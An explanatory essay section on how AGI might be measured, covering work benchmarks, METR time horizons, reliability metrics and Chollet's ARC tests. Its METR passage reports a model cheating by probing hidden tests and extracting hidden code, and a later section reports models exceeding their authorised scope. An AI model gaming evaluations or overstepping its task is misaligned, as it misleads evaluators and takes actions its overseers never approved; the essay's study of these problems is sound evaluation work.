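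Some of the rise came from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had one hour per project and little relevant software. The 2026 systems had up to 24 hours, more than thirty professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 per cent even though the testers had already extended the time limit and added software. Better models therefore probably account for much of the increase since then, although Fable 5 also had a budget of 150 dollars per project, three times that of the other two.

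The results also show why the evaluators have to be people. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older AI models, but the automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9 per cent, almost three times the rate from human evaluators.

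### Why the two scores are so far apart

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI work with professional work, but in February 2026 the top scores were 74 per cent on GDPval and 4 per cent on the index. The index's freelance projects take people four times as long as GDPval's tasks, but that may not explain the gap, because the Center for AI Safety later found that, within the index, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes.

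Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* suggests that GDPval gives detailed instructions, whereas real freelance briefs leave things out. This doesn't fit well with how the index was made, because Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to complete the project. Brand and Burnham also describe both benchmarks as supplying everything the worker needs.

The kind of work seems to explain more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, usually to produce office documents, which current models are good at. The index consists largely of video, design, 3D modelling and audio, which they are much worse at. This mix is partly a side effect of the grading. Evaluators have to inspect the product in a web viewer, so Mazeika and colleagues left out work such as back-end programming, where models might have done well.

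A third benchmark suggests that scores depend on more than subject matter. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, most of which require written answers, and it mixes the relevant files with duplicates and files from unrelated projects. The top score in February 2026 was 30 per cent, although people need only about two hours for a task. The extra files may be one reason for the low score. Another is that the benchmark's developers revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

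None of these numbers measures the share of paid work that AI can do. GDPval covers 44 of the 831 occupations in its wage data, and the index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Both leave out work that involves talking to a client or a colleague.

### From finished tasks to finished output

If AI systems do a large part of a job, the people who use them should produce much more. Software is the best place to check, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves public records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on their use of AI tools. It compares the number of commits, or saved changes to a program, made by developers who started using a tool with the number made by similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete raised commits by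 40 per cent, agents that work interactively with the programmer brought the cumulative gain to 140 per cent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent.

Releases of finished software rose by only about 30 per cent. The number of new apps grew moderately in four app marketplaces, but total app use didn't increase.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by weak links. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and approve the release, and faster coding does little to speed up these steps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other: zero means that they are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and large values mean that they are nearly interchangeable. With an elasticity of 0.25, and equal weights chosen here for simplicity, economists' standard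 formula for output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where A is the work done by AI, H is the human work, and both start at 1. If A rises by 180 per cent to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by only 24 per cent. Even an infinite amount of AI work would raise it by no more than 26 per cent.

An earlier study found much smaller effects. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of the functions in American Python code. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that AI use had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6 per cent by the end of 2024, and that only experienced programmers gained. Those figures predate most autonomous agents and measure code contributions rather than released products.

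None of this proves that AI systems couldn't do the remaining steps. Demirer and colleagues measured what people achieve with AI, so the bottleneck would disappear if a future system could also review code and decide what to build. The flat app usage is even weaker evidence against AI, because people have limited time for apps, however good the programmers are. But as long as human effort sets the limit, software development is not "highly autonomous".

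### Is a job a list of tasks?

The weak links support a common objection to task benchmarks, that a job is more than a list of tasks. A bookkeeper also decides which task comes first, notices an odd invoice because she remembers last year's, and takes the blame if the accounts are wrong. Brand and Burnham expect that even an AI system with a perfect score on these benchmarks would change how people work without replacing them. Workers would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

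A defender of task lists can reply that planning and checking are tasks too, so testers should add them. Epoch AI did roughly this with its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where the worker has to find the context first. They marked the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 per cent of the available marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round with six models, including these two newer ones, in which none met the standard for an employee. Epoch is one small organisation with unusual work, but a model that earns two thirds of the marks clearly can't do two thirds of an employee's work, since a report with a third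 of its requirements missing may be unusable.

Nilsson's measure avoids this problem by counting only whole jobs, but it can miss job losses because employers can rearrange the work. Suppose ten clerks each spend nine tenths of their time on data entry and the rest on calming angry customers. A system that does only the data entry can't hold any of the ten jobs, so Nilsson's share stays at zero, but the firm could give all the angry customers to one clerk and dismiss the other nine. The computer scientist Ernest Davis similarly points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. A motorway operator, for example, doesn't need a robot toll collector if a camera can read number plates. Testers would therefore have to report both tasks and jobs to give a fair picture of a system's effect on employment.

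### When the valuable work changes

Work also loses much of its market value once machines can do it. Suppose two kinds of work each earn half of all wages, and a system learns to do the first kind for a tenth of the price. If people buy the same amount as before, they now spend 5 on the first kind for every 50 on the second. The system's share of all valuable work falls from half on the day it arrives to about 9 per cent afterwards, although its abilities haven't changed. Measured this way, machines might never do most valuable work.

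The best reply is to fix the list in advance, as statisticians do when they track the price of the same basket of groceries from year to year. Mazeika and colleagues have a measure of this kind, which they call autoflation. It is the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing their fixed set of projects:

$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \min(H_i, C_i)}{\sum_i H_i}$$

Here H is what the freelancer charged for project i, and C is the lowest cost of completing it with an AI system, or infinity if no system completes it. Suppose freelancers charge 100 dollars for one project and 300 for another, and AI can do only the first, for 10 dollars. The total cost falls from 400 dollars to 310, so autoflation is 22.5 per cent.

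A fixed list goes out of date, however. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services shifts as AI use grows, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. In *Import AI 464*, Clark (2026) contrasts the rising automation rate with the growth of people's comparative advantage, the work they remain relatively better at. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is not a neutral observer. A fixed list tracks only automation. It can show whether machines can do what people did in 2025, but a worker choosing a career would need to know about both trends.

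### Price, law and custom

Whether firms adopt a system depends on more than its ability. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because laws, habits and procedures had to change first. For this reason, they test abilities directly. Similarly, a legal ban on using a system doesn't lower its rating on Morris and colleagues' levels.

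This reply works less well for price, because a system that costs more than the worker hasn't clearly outperformed her. Fable 5 could spend up to 150 dollars on each freelance project and succeeded on 15.8 per cent of them. At full spending, each accepted project would cost about 950 dollars before the cost of checking, against an average of 633 for the freelancers. The true figure is lower, since many projects finished under budget, and a firm that could predict which projects would succeed would pay far less. Autoflation leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

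Some jobs pose a different problem because customers want a human being to do them. Some parents would refuse a machine as a nursery teacher however well it taught, and a concert audience may want to watch a person play. A machine can't outperform people at such work if being a person is part of the service. The word "most" in the charter allows these exceptions, provided they remain a minority of paid work.

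### One system or many, and work done by hand

OpenAI's charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so a thousand programs that each did one job could together satisfy its definition. This is a serious flaw in a definition of general intelligence, though it doesn't matter to someone worried about unemployment, because a program that does only one job can still replace a worker. Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a special program for each.

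Testers can tell a general system from a collection of narrow ones by giving it a job that didn't exist when its makers built it. A general system would only need training, as a new employee does, while the collection would need a new program. This test is better than requiring one system to do everything, because it isn't obvious what counts as one system. When the Remote Labor Index launched, for example, the agents in it could use separate models for images, speech and video.

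Physical work is missing from both benchmarks. Mazeika and colleagues excluded it, and the 60 per cent rule for GDPval removes most manual occupations. Neither the charter's wording nor Nilsson's list of jobs is limited to mental work, though someone who thinks AGI should cover only mental work will find the omission acceptable. A system could get a perfect score on both tests without being able to clean a hotel room. Anyone who claimed that such a system outperformed people at most economically valuable work would still have to show that the work people do at a computer is worth more than all other work.

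## Doing assigned work reliably

An employer needs to know whether a system's failures are predictable, as well as how often it succeeds on average. Suppose two systems each run the payroll for ten companies every month, and each gets nine right, a score of 90 per cent. One always fails on the same company, which has an unusual pension scheme, while the other fails on a different company each month, and nobody can predict which. A firm using the first system can give the difficult payroll to a person and leave the rest to the system, but a firm using the second has to check all ten payrolls every month.

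A tester can tell them apart only by running each task several times and looking at the results for each task, because a single average, such as a win rate on GDPval, doesn't show the difference.

### Succeeding every time

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure of this in *τ-bench*, which simulates customer service with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to help while following a written policy and using tools that read and change a database. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. The shop's rules allow either the return or the exchange, but not both, so the agent has to work out how much she would save with each. Afterwards, software checks that the database matches the only correct final state and that the agent's messages contained the right amounts.

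Programmers already had a measure, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits code, because a programmer can test ten attempts and keep one that works. A shop can't send a customer eight refunds and keep the correct one. Yao and colleagues therefore defined pass^k as the probability that all k attempts succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

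$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

If p is 90 per cent, pass@8 is almost exactly 100 per cent and pass^8 is about 43 per cent. An agent that handles a request correctly nine times in ten is therefore more likely than not to get it wrong for at least one of the next eight customers.

In practice nobody knows p, so testers run a task n times, count the c successes and estimate

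$$\text{pass}^k \approx \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The pass^k estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. If nine out of ten runs succeed, only nine of the 45 possible groups of eight leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^8 is 20 per cent. A system with a true success rate of 90 per cent has a true pass^8 of 43 per cent, which is 0.9 to the eighth power. Over many repetitions the estimates average 43 per cent, because the system will get all ten runs right about a third of the time and receive an estimate of 100 per cent, which offsets the low estimates. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power would give an average of 55 per cent, which is too high.

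Testers then average the estimates over all tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61 per cent of single attempts at the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25 per cent. Its pass^8 would have been only 2 per cent if it had had the same 61 per cent chance on every task, and 61 per cent if it had always solved some tasks and never solved the others. The real figure lies between these, so GPT-4o handled some requests reliably and others only some of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, but the same comparison works for any system.

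### Long chains of steps

Similar arithmetic applies within a single job. If a job has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability p^n. Two systems that get 99 per cent and 99.9 per cent of steps right would score almost the same on a test of single steps, but on a job of 100 steps the first would succeed only 37 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent.

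This calculation underestimates the success rate of anyone who can fix their mistakes. If the system with a 1 per cent error rate fixes half of its errors, it finishes the job 61 per cent of the time. But the calculation can also overestimate the success rate, because one error may cause others. A bookkeeper who enters the wrong exchange rate in January will get the February totals wrong too.

Real jobs also don't come divided into equal steps, so this formula is hard to apply directly. One way around this is to measure a job's length by how long a person takes to do it.

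### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task that the system completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where there are no reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks. An agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. Zhao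 (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes this curve as

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, an 80% chance for a 15-minute task and a 20% chance for a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

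The time horizon measures how long a task takes a person. People often mistake it for how long an agent can work alone, but agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also treats a task as a single piece of work that people couldn't easily divide among themselves, so solving a thousand one-hour maths problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task.

The people whose times serve as the baseline know nothing about the project beforehand, so they are more like new freelancers than established employees. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a system can do what an experienced employee does in two hours. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that software can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

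An employer would usually want a horizon at 99 per cent, but METR doesn't publish one. Measuring it would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are hard to design and time. A few broken tasks would also ruin the measurement. If 2 per cent of the tasks were impossible because of faulty scoring, even a perfect system couldn't reach 99 per cent.

### A constant chance of failure?

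If there were a simple rule connecting the 50% horizon to higher success rates, nobody would need to measure the 99% horizon directly. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has got. In survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail, this chance is the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate gives

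$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. It acts like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why it can't simply do two one-day tasks to complete a two-day task. Ord thought that long tasks might consist of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

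Under the model, the 80% horizon would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon would be about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon. At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, systems would need roughly another four years to complete, with 99% reliability, tasks as long as those they could already complete with 50% reliability.

One can check the prediction against three models that METR tested on its original suite. Ord gives the horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5. METR put that model's 80% horizon at 27 minutes.

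| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 50 min | 93 min | 27 min |

Noise might explain the small gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the prediction for Claude Opus 4.5 is more than three times too high. METR later corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, but even if the correct 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 were a fifth shorter, the prediction would still be 75 minutes.

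The obvious explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Ord himself dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in February 2026, writing in a passage Zhao quotes that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on".

Zhao objects that the curve can't show this, because it mixes different tasks. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate within each task, but its half-life is 20 minutes on 30 per cent of the tasks and ten hours on the rest. It would then succeed on about 80 per cent of 27-minute tasks and 50 per cent of tasks lasting 4 hours 50 minutes, which are the figures for Claude Opus 4.5. The overall curve flattens even though the hazard rate never changes during a task, because the agent already fails most of the short half-life tasks that take humans an hour or two. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote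 to his original paper.

METR's results for GPT-5 also show that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. This helps an employer who can learn which tasks fall into which group, but it makes the half-life a poor guide to any particular job. In the imaginary mixture above, the 99% horizon would be less than a minute, while Ord's rule would predict about four minutes.

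Zhao looked at pairs of runs to find out what happens within tasks. If the hazard rate is constant on every task, and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, both runs succeeded more often than a constant hazard rate would predict. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which requiring four runs to all succeed shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3, rather than the factor of four expected with a constant hazard rate.

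Taken at face value, these results suggest that the hazard rate rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view. Zhao doesn't draw that conclusion. The same pattern would appear if difficulty for an AI system grew faster than the time a human needs, and in METR's newer data the result disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that people actually timed. To settle the question, testers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths. Until they do, employers should measure reliability on their own tasks instead of calculating it from a 50% horizon.

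### What METR can still measure

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger suite of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new figures mostly lay within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026). But the new suite soon became too easy for the strongest models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, a METR researcher, stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy". To find the upper end of a model's range, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest.

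In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the current tasks. Measured differences between models above that limit are therefore mostly noise.

Cheating caused a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In its summary of that evaluation, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. It warned that the resulting horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had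 to approve the summary before METR published it.)

An agent's success rate can depend heavily on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 57 per cent if the tester excludes the attempts with cheating. For an employer, 40 per cent is the most sensible figure, because a customer has no use for software that passes the tests without working. A tester worried about dangerous abilities might reasonably want the other figures too, since an agent that cheated may have been able to solve the task honestly.

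METR published a further update in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR staff judged that none of the evaluations the models designed for them were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't show that a system can do other work of the same length.

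The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between tests and work is growing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses OpenAI's records of its own research work to argue that the 80% horizon on that work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. Such records are better evidence about work than a benchmark can provide. But the staff presumably give a better model harder tasks, which would make its improvement look smaller.

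### Four parts of reliability

An employer wants to know more than how reliably an agent repeats a task under identical conditions, because customers word their requests differently and databases sometimes fail to respond. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people.

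| Part | Question | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | reworded instructions, tool failures, and changed names and data formats |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it has probably failed? | the agent rates its own confidence after each task |
| Safety | How serious are its failures? | a language model looks for broken rules and grades the harm |

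They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. The second consisted of 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They left out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Such errors can make a good agent look both unreliable and overconfident.

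Over those two years, overall reliability improved only a little, although the models became much more accurate. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures and changed data formats well, but many were sensitive to wording, so an agent might respond correctly to "cancel my subscription" and get "end my plan" wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach the same problem.

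Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but they were not always better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. An agent that reports 80 per cent confidence on every task and succeeds on 80 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a manager decide which tasks to check. The manager needs the agent to be less confident about the tasks it fails. On GAIA, the models' ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones had not noticeably improved, and it had become worse in some of the newest models.

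The finding about consistency needs more caution because of how Rabanser and colleagues calculate it. Their score for the consistency of results is

$$C = \frac{(2\hat{p}_1-1)^2+(2\hat{p}_2-1)^2+\dots+(2\hat{p}_T-1)^2}{T}$$

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ is the success rate on each numbered task. The predictable payroll system scores 1, because it always succeeds or always fails on each company. A system with a 90 per cent chance on every company scores 0.64. That is the distinction an employer wants. But a system that fails every task every time also scores 1. If a better model then succeeds on three of five attempts at each task, its score falls to 0.04. Some of the lack of progress in consistency may therefore come from models starting to solve tasks that they used to fail every time. This can't explain why they remain sensitive to wording or why they find it hard to spot their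 own failures.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because a rare disaster barely changes an average. An agent that causes no harm in 99 runs and deletes a company's records in the hundredth would get 0.99 for safety. Recent models broke fewer rules than older ones, and most violations were minor. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each.

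Tests of later models have mainly measured whether they make up facts, and the results vary widely. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent on OpenAI's own tests, while the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 51 per cent on a different test. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the best score on Artificial Analysis's newer index of factual knowledge and hallucination was 54, on a scale from −100 to +100. An employer can't infer a general error rate from any of these numbers, because the rate depends so much on the questions.

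### Staying within the assignment

A system can also complete a task by doing something nobody authorised. Suppose a bookkeeper needs her manager's approval for a payment, can't reach him, and logs in under his name to approve it. The supplier gets paid on time, and she would pass a test that checked only the payment. τ-bench has this weakness. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the shop's policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass.

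A developer may refuse to release a model that oversteps what it was authorised to do, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned an October 2026 release, but Live Science reports that it abandoned the rollout over safety concerns. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). High scores on assigned tasks couldn't make up for that, because each new ability also gives a system more ways to overstep.

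The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had apparently done better. OpenAI said that it never exceeded the scope of its tasks in security evaluations, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in almost half of the test cases. If the company's claims about its own models are right, one version can stay within scope in testing and the next can exceed it, so testers have to check every version.

Relative improvements are harder to use. Tom's Hardware reports that Google says Gemini 4 Carbon cuts overreach by 26 per cent. If a model used to overstep in one task out of ten, that cut would leave it overstepping in about one out of fourteen. A tester also has to report how much work the agent completes, since an agent could avoid overstepping entirely by asking permission for everything.

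### How much reliability is enough

People are unreliable too. Ord estimated from METR's data that human testers succeeded on only about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. Their success rate fell more slowly on longer tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict, and was still above 20 per cent at 12 hours. (A constant rate predicts 0.4 per cent; Ord's figure of 6.25 per cent is an arithmetical error.) The difference could mean that people are better at recovering from mistakes, or only that the data include both stronger and weaker workers.

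People make mistakes, so AGI should not have to be perfect. A fair standard is the failure rate of a competent person doing the same job with the same supervision. This comparison works less well when many firms use the same model, because every copy may misread the same new tax form in the same week, whereas human bookkeepers make different mistakes. An equal failure rate is also not enough if the system's failures are much more serious than a person's.

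Another reply is that an unreliable worker can be part of a reliable system if its work is easy to check. When a program can recognise a correct answer, the relevant measure is pass@k. An agent that succeeds on 60 per cent of attempts has a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one correct answer in five independent attempts. A person can also do the checking, and Rabanser and colleagues think that human review has helped coding assistants become popular despite their errors.

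Whether human review saves time depends on how long it takes. Suppose a person needs T hours to do a job and c hours to check the system's version, and redoes the job whenever the system gets it wrong. If the system succeeds with probability p, the average time is c + (1 − p)T. This is less than T only if

$$c < pT$$

If an AI system succeeds 50 per cent of the time, giving it a two-hour job saves time only if checking the result takes less than an hour. Checking whether a web page loads is quick, but a legal opinion may take almost as long to check as to write.

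Easy checking also fails when the attempts aren't independent. GPT-5 never succeeded on about a third of the tasks in METR's middle range, and more attempts would probably not have helped much. Checking a finished action doesn't help if nobody can undo it, such as a payment the agent has already sent. Checkers can also make mistakes. If an agent is right 60 per cent of the time and the checker accepts every correct answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, about 6 per cent of the accepted work will be wrong. Retrying until an answer passes doesn't reduce that share. An agent that cheats increases it by producing wrong answers that the checker is especially likely to accept.

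The remaining objection is that nobody has said what success rate AGI would need. The definitions should address this, but one rate wouldn't suit every task, because the right rate depends on the cost of failure. If success saves G dollars and failure costs L dollars, using the system without checks saves money on average only if its success rate exceeds L/(L + G). For an invoice that saves 50 dollars when it is right and costs 450 when it is wrong, the rate must be above 90 per cent. If a mistake costs 50,000 dollars, the rate must be above 99.9 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues likewise argue that an agent with a 90 per cent success rate may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. They cite American aviation regulators' target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

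A definition of AGI could therefore require a system to match a competent person's failure rate for each job, rather than set one rate for all jobs. It is difficult to show that a system meets this standard in jobs where people rarely fail. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand tasks, testers would need to see it complete about 3,000 fresh tasks without failure, far more than the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite.

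## Learning a new skill efficiently: Chollet's definition and the ARC tests

Running 3,000 payrolls without a failure would show that a system is reliable, but not how much training it needed. Its developers might have trained it on ten million old payrolls, and it might need another ten million when the firm opens an office abroad. The bookkeeper who learned a new expense rule from three claims could probably pick up the foreign rules in a few days. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, based a definition of intelligence on this difference.

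### How to buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a test of skill alone can't measure intelligence, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying more training data. A high score may then come from what the developers put in, and the system may fail as soon as the task changes.

Skill is much better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that would also have let her learn many other things. A chess program needn't have these abilities, because its programmers used their own to create it. Chollet thinks that people who call the program intelligent confuse intelligence with something that intelligence produced. In his view, skill at a single task demonstrates intelligence in a machine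 only if the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

Chollet does not object to measuring skill when skill is all one wants. A firm whose payroll never changed could ignore how its software had learned the job. But most jobs change in ways that no developer foresees, and an employer who wants a machine to cope with those changes needs to know how well it learns. Joscha Bach also judges machines by how well they learn, and Chollet tried to quantify this ability.

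### Dividing by what the learner was given

Chollet's formula is long, but a simplified version keeps its main parts:

$$I \approx \text{average over all tasks in the scope of}\ \left[\, S \times \frac{GD}{P+E} \,\right]$$

The scope is the set of tasks on which we want to measure the system's intelligence. It could be board games or everything that people can learn, and a system may do well on one and badly on the other.

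S is the value of reaching the required skill at a task, and is zero if the system never reaches it.

Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the share of the solution that the training examples leave out. It is 0 if the simplest method that fits the examples also works in the test, and close to 1 if that method is almost useless there.

P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system had at the start. E is experience, the relevant new information the system receives while it learns. Chollet measures GD, P and E relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. His full formula also averages over the courses of training a system might get.

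Experience in this sense is the amount of new information a system receives, not the number of examples, so an example that contains nothing new adds nothing to E. But information that a system fails to take in counts again when the system has to receive it again, so a slow learner can have an E well above 1.

Suppose the bookkeeper and a program both learn the new expense rule and end up equally good at it, so S is 1 for each. The training claims leave out half of the solution, so GD is 0.5. Both already had a fifth of what they needed, such as arithmetic, so P is 0.2. She learns the rest from three claims, so her E is 0.3 and she scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The program makes poor use of each claim and needs thousands, so its E is 2.3 and it scores 0.5/(0.2 + 2.3) = 0.2. By this measure, she is five times as intelligent as the program on this task, even though they are equally skilled.

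A third system, whose programmer had typed in the whole rule, would have a P of 1 and an E of 0, so it would score 0.5, higher than the program that learned. This looks wrong, but averaging over a scope of many tasks corrects it. Over ten different tasks, the third system scores 0.5 once and zero nine times, for an average of 0.05, while a slow learner that manages all ten still averages 0.2. But a programmer who knew all ten tasks in advance could type in ten solutions and raise the average to 0.5. A fair test therefore needs tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system.

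Like Legg and Hutter's measure, Chollet's relies on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. It is more useful as a guide to designing tests. If testers give everyone tasks that need the same few priors, supply very few examples and never repeat a task, differences in skill should mostly reflect differences in learning.

### Puzzles with a new rule every time

Chollet published the paper with a test of this kind, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. A puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each no larger than 30 by 30 cells. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

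Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives the example of a rule that removes everything except the largest structure. In the first pair of such a puzzle, the input grid might contain a red block of nine cells, a blue block of four and a single green cell, while the output grid contains only the red block. This pair also fits the rule "keep the red block". The second pair could rule that out by making the blue block the largest and removing the red one. The largest block in the test grid might then be yellow, a colour that appeared in neither pair, and a solver who has understood the rule will keep it.

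Solving the puzzles requires only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as counting, simple geometry, and the idea that an object stays the same when it moves. Nearly everyone has this knowledge, so it should give nobody an advantage. Two to six examples are too few for ordinary statistical learning, and stored answers don't help because every puzzle has its own rule.

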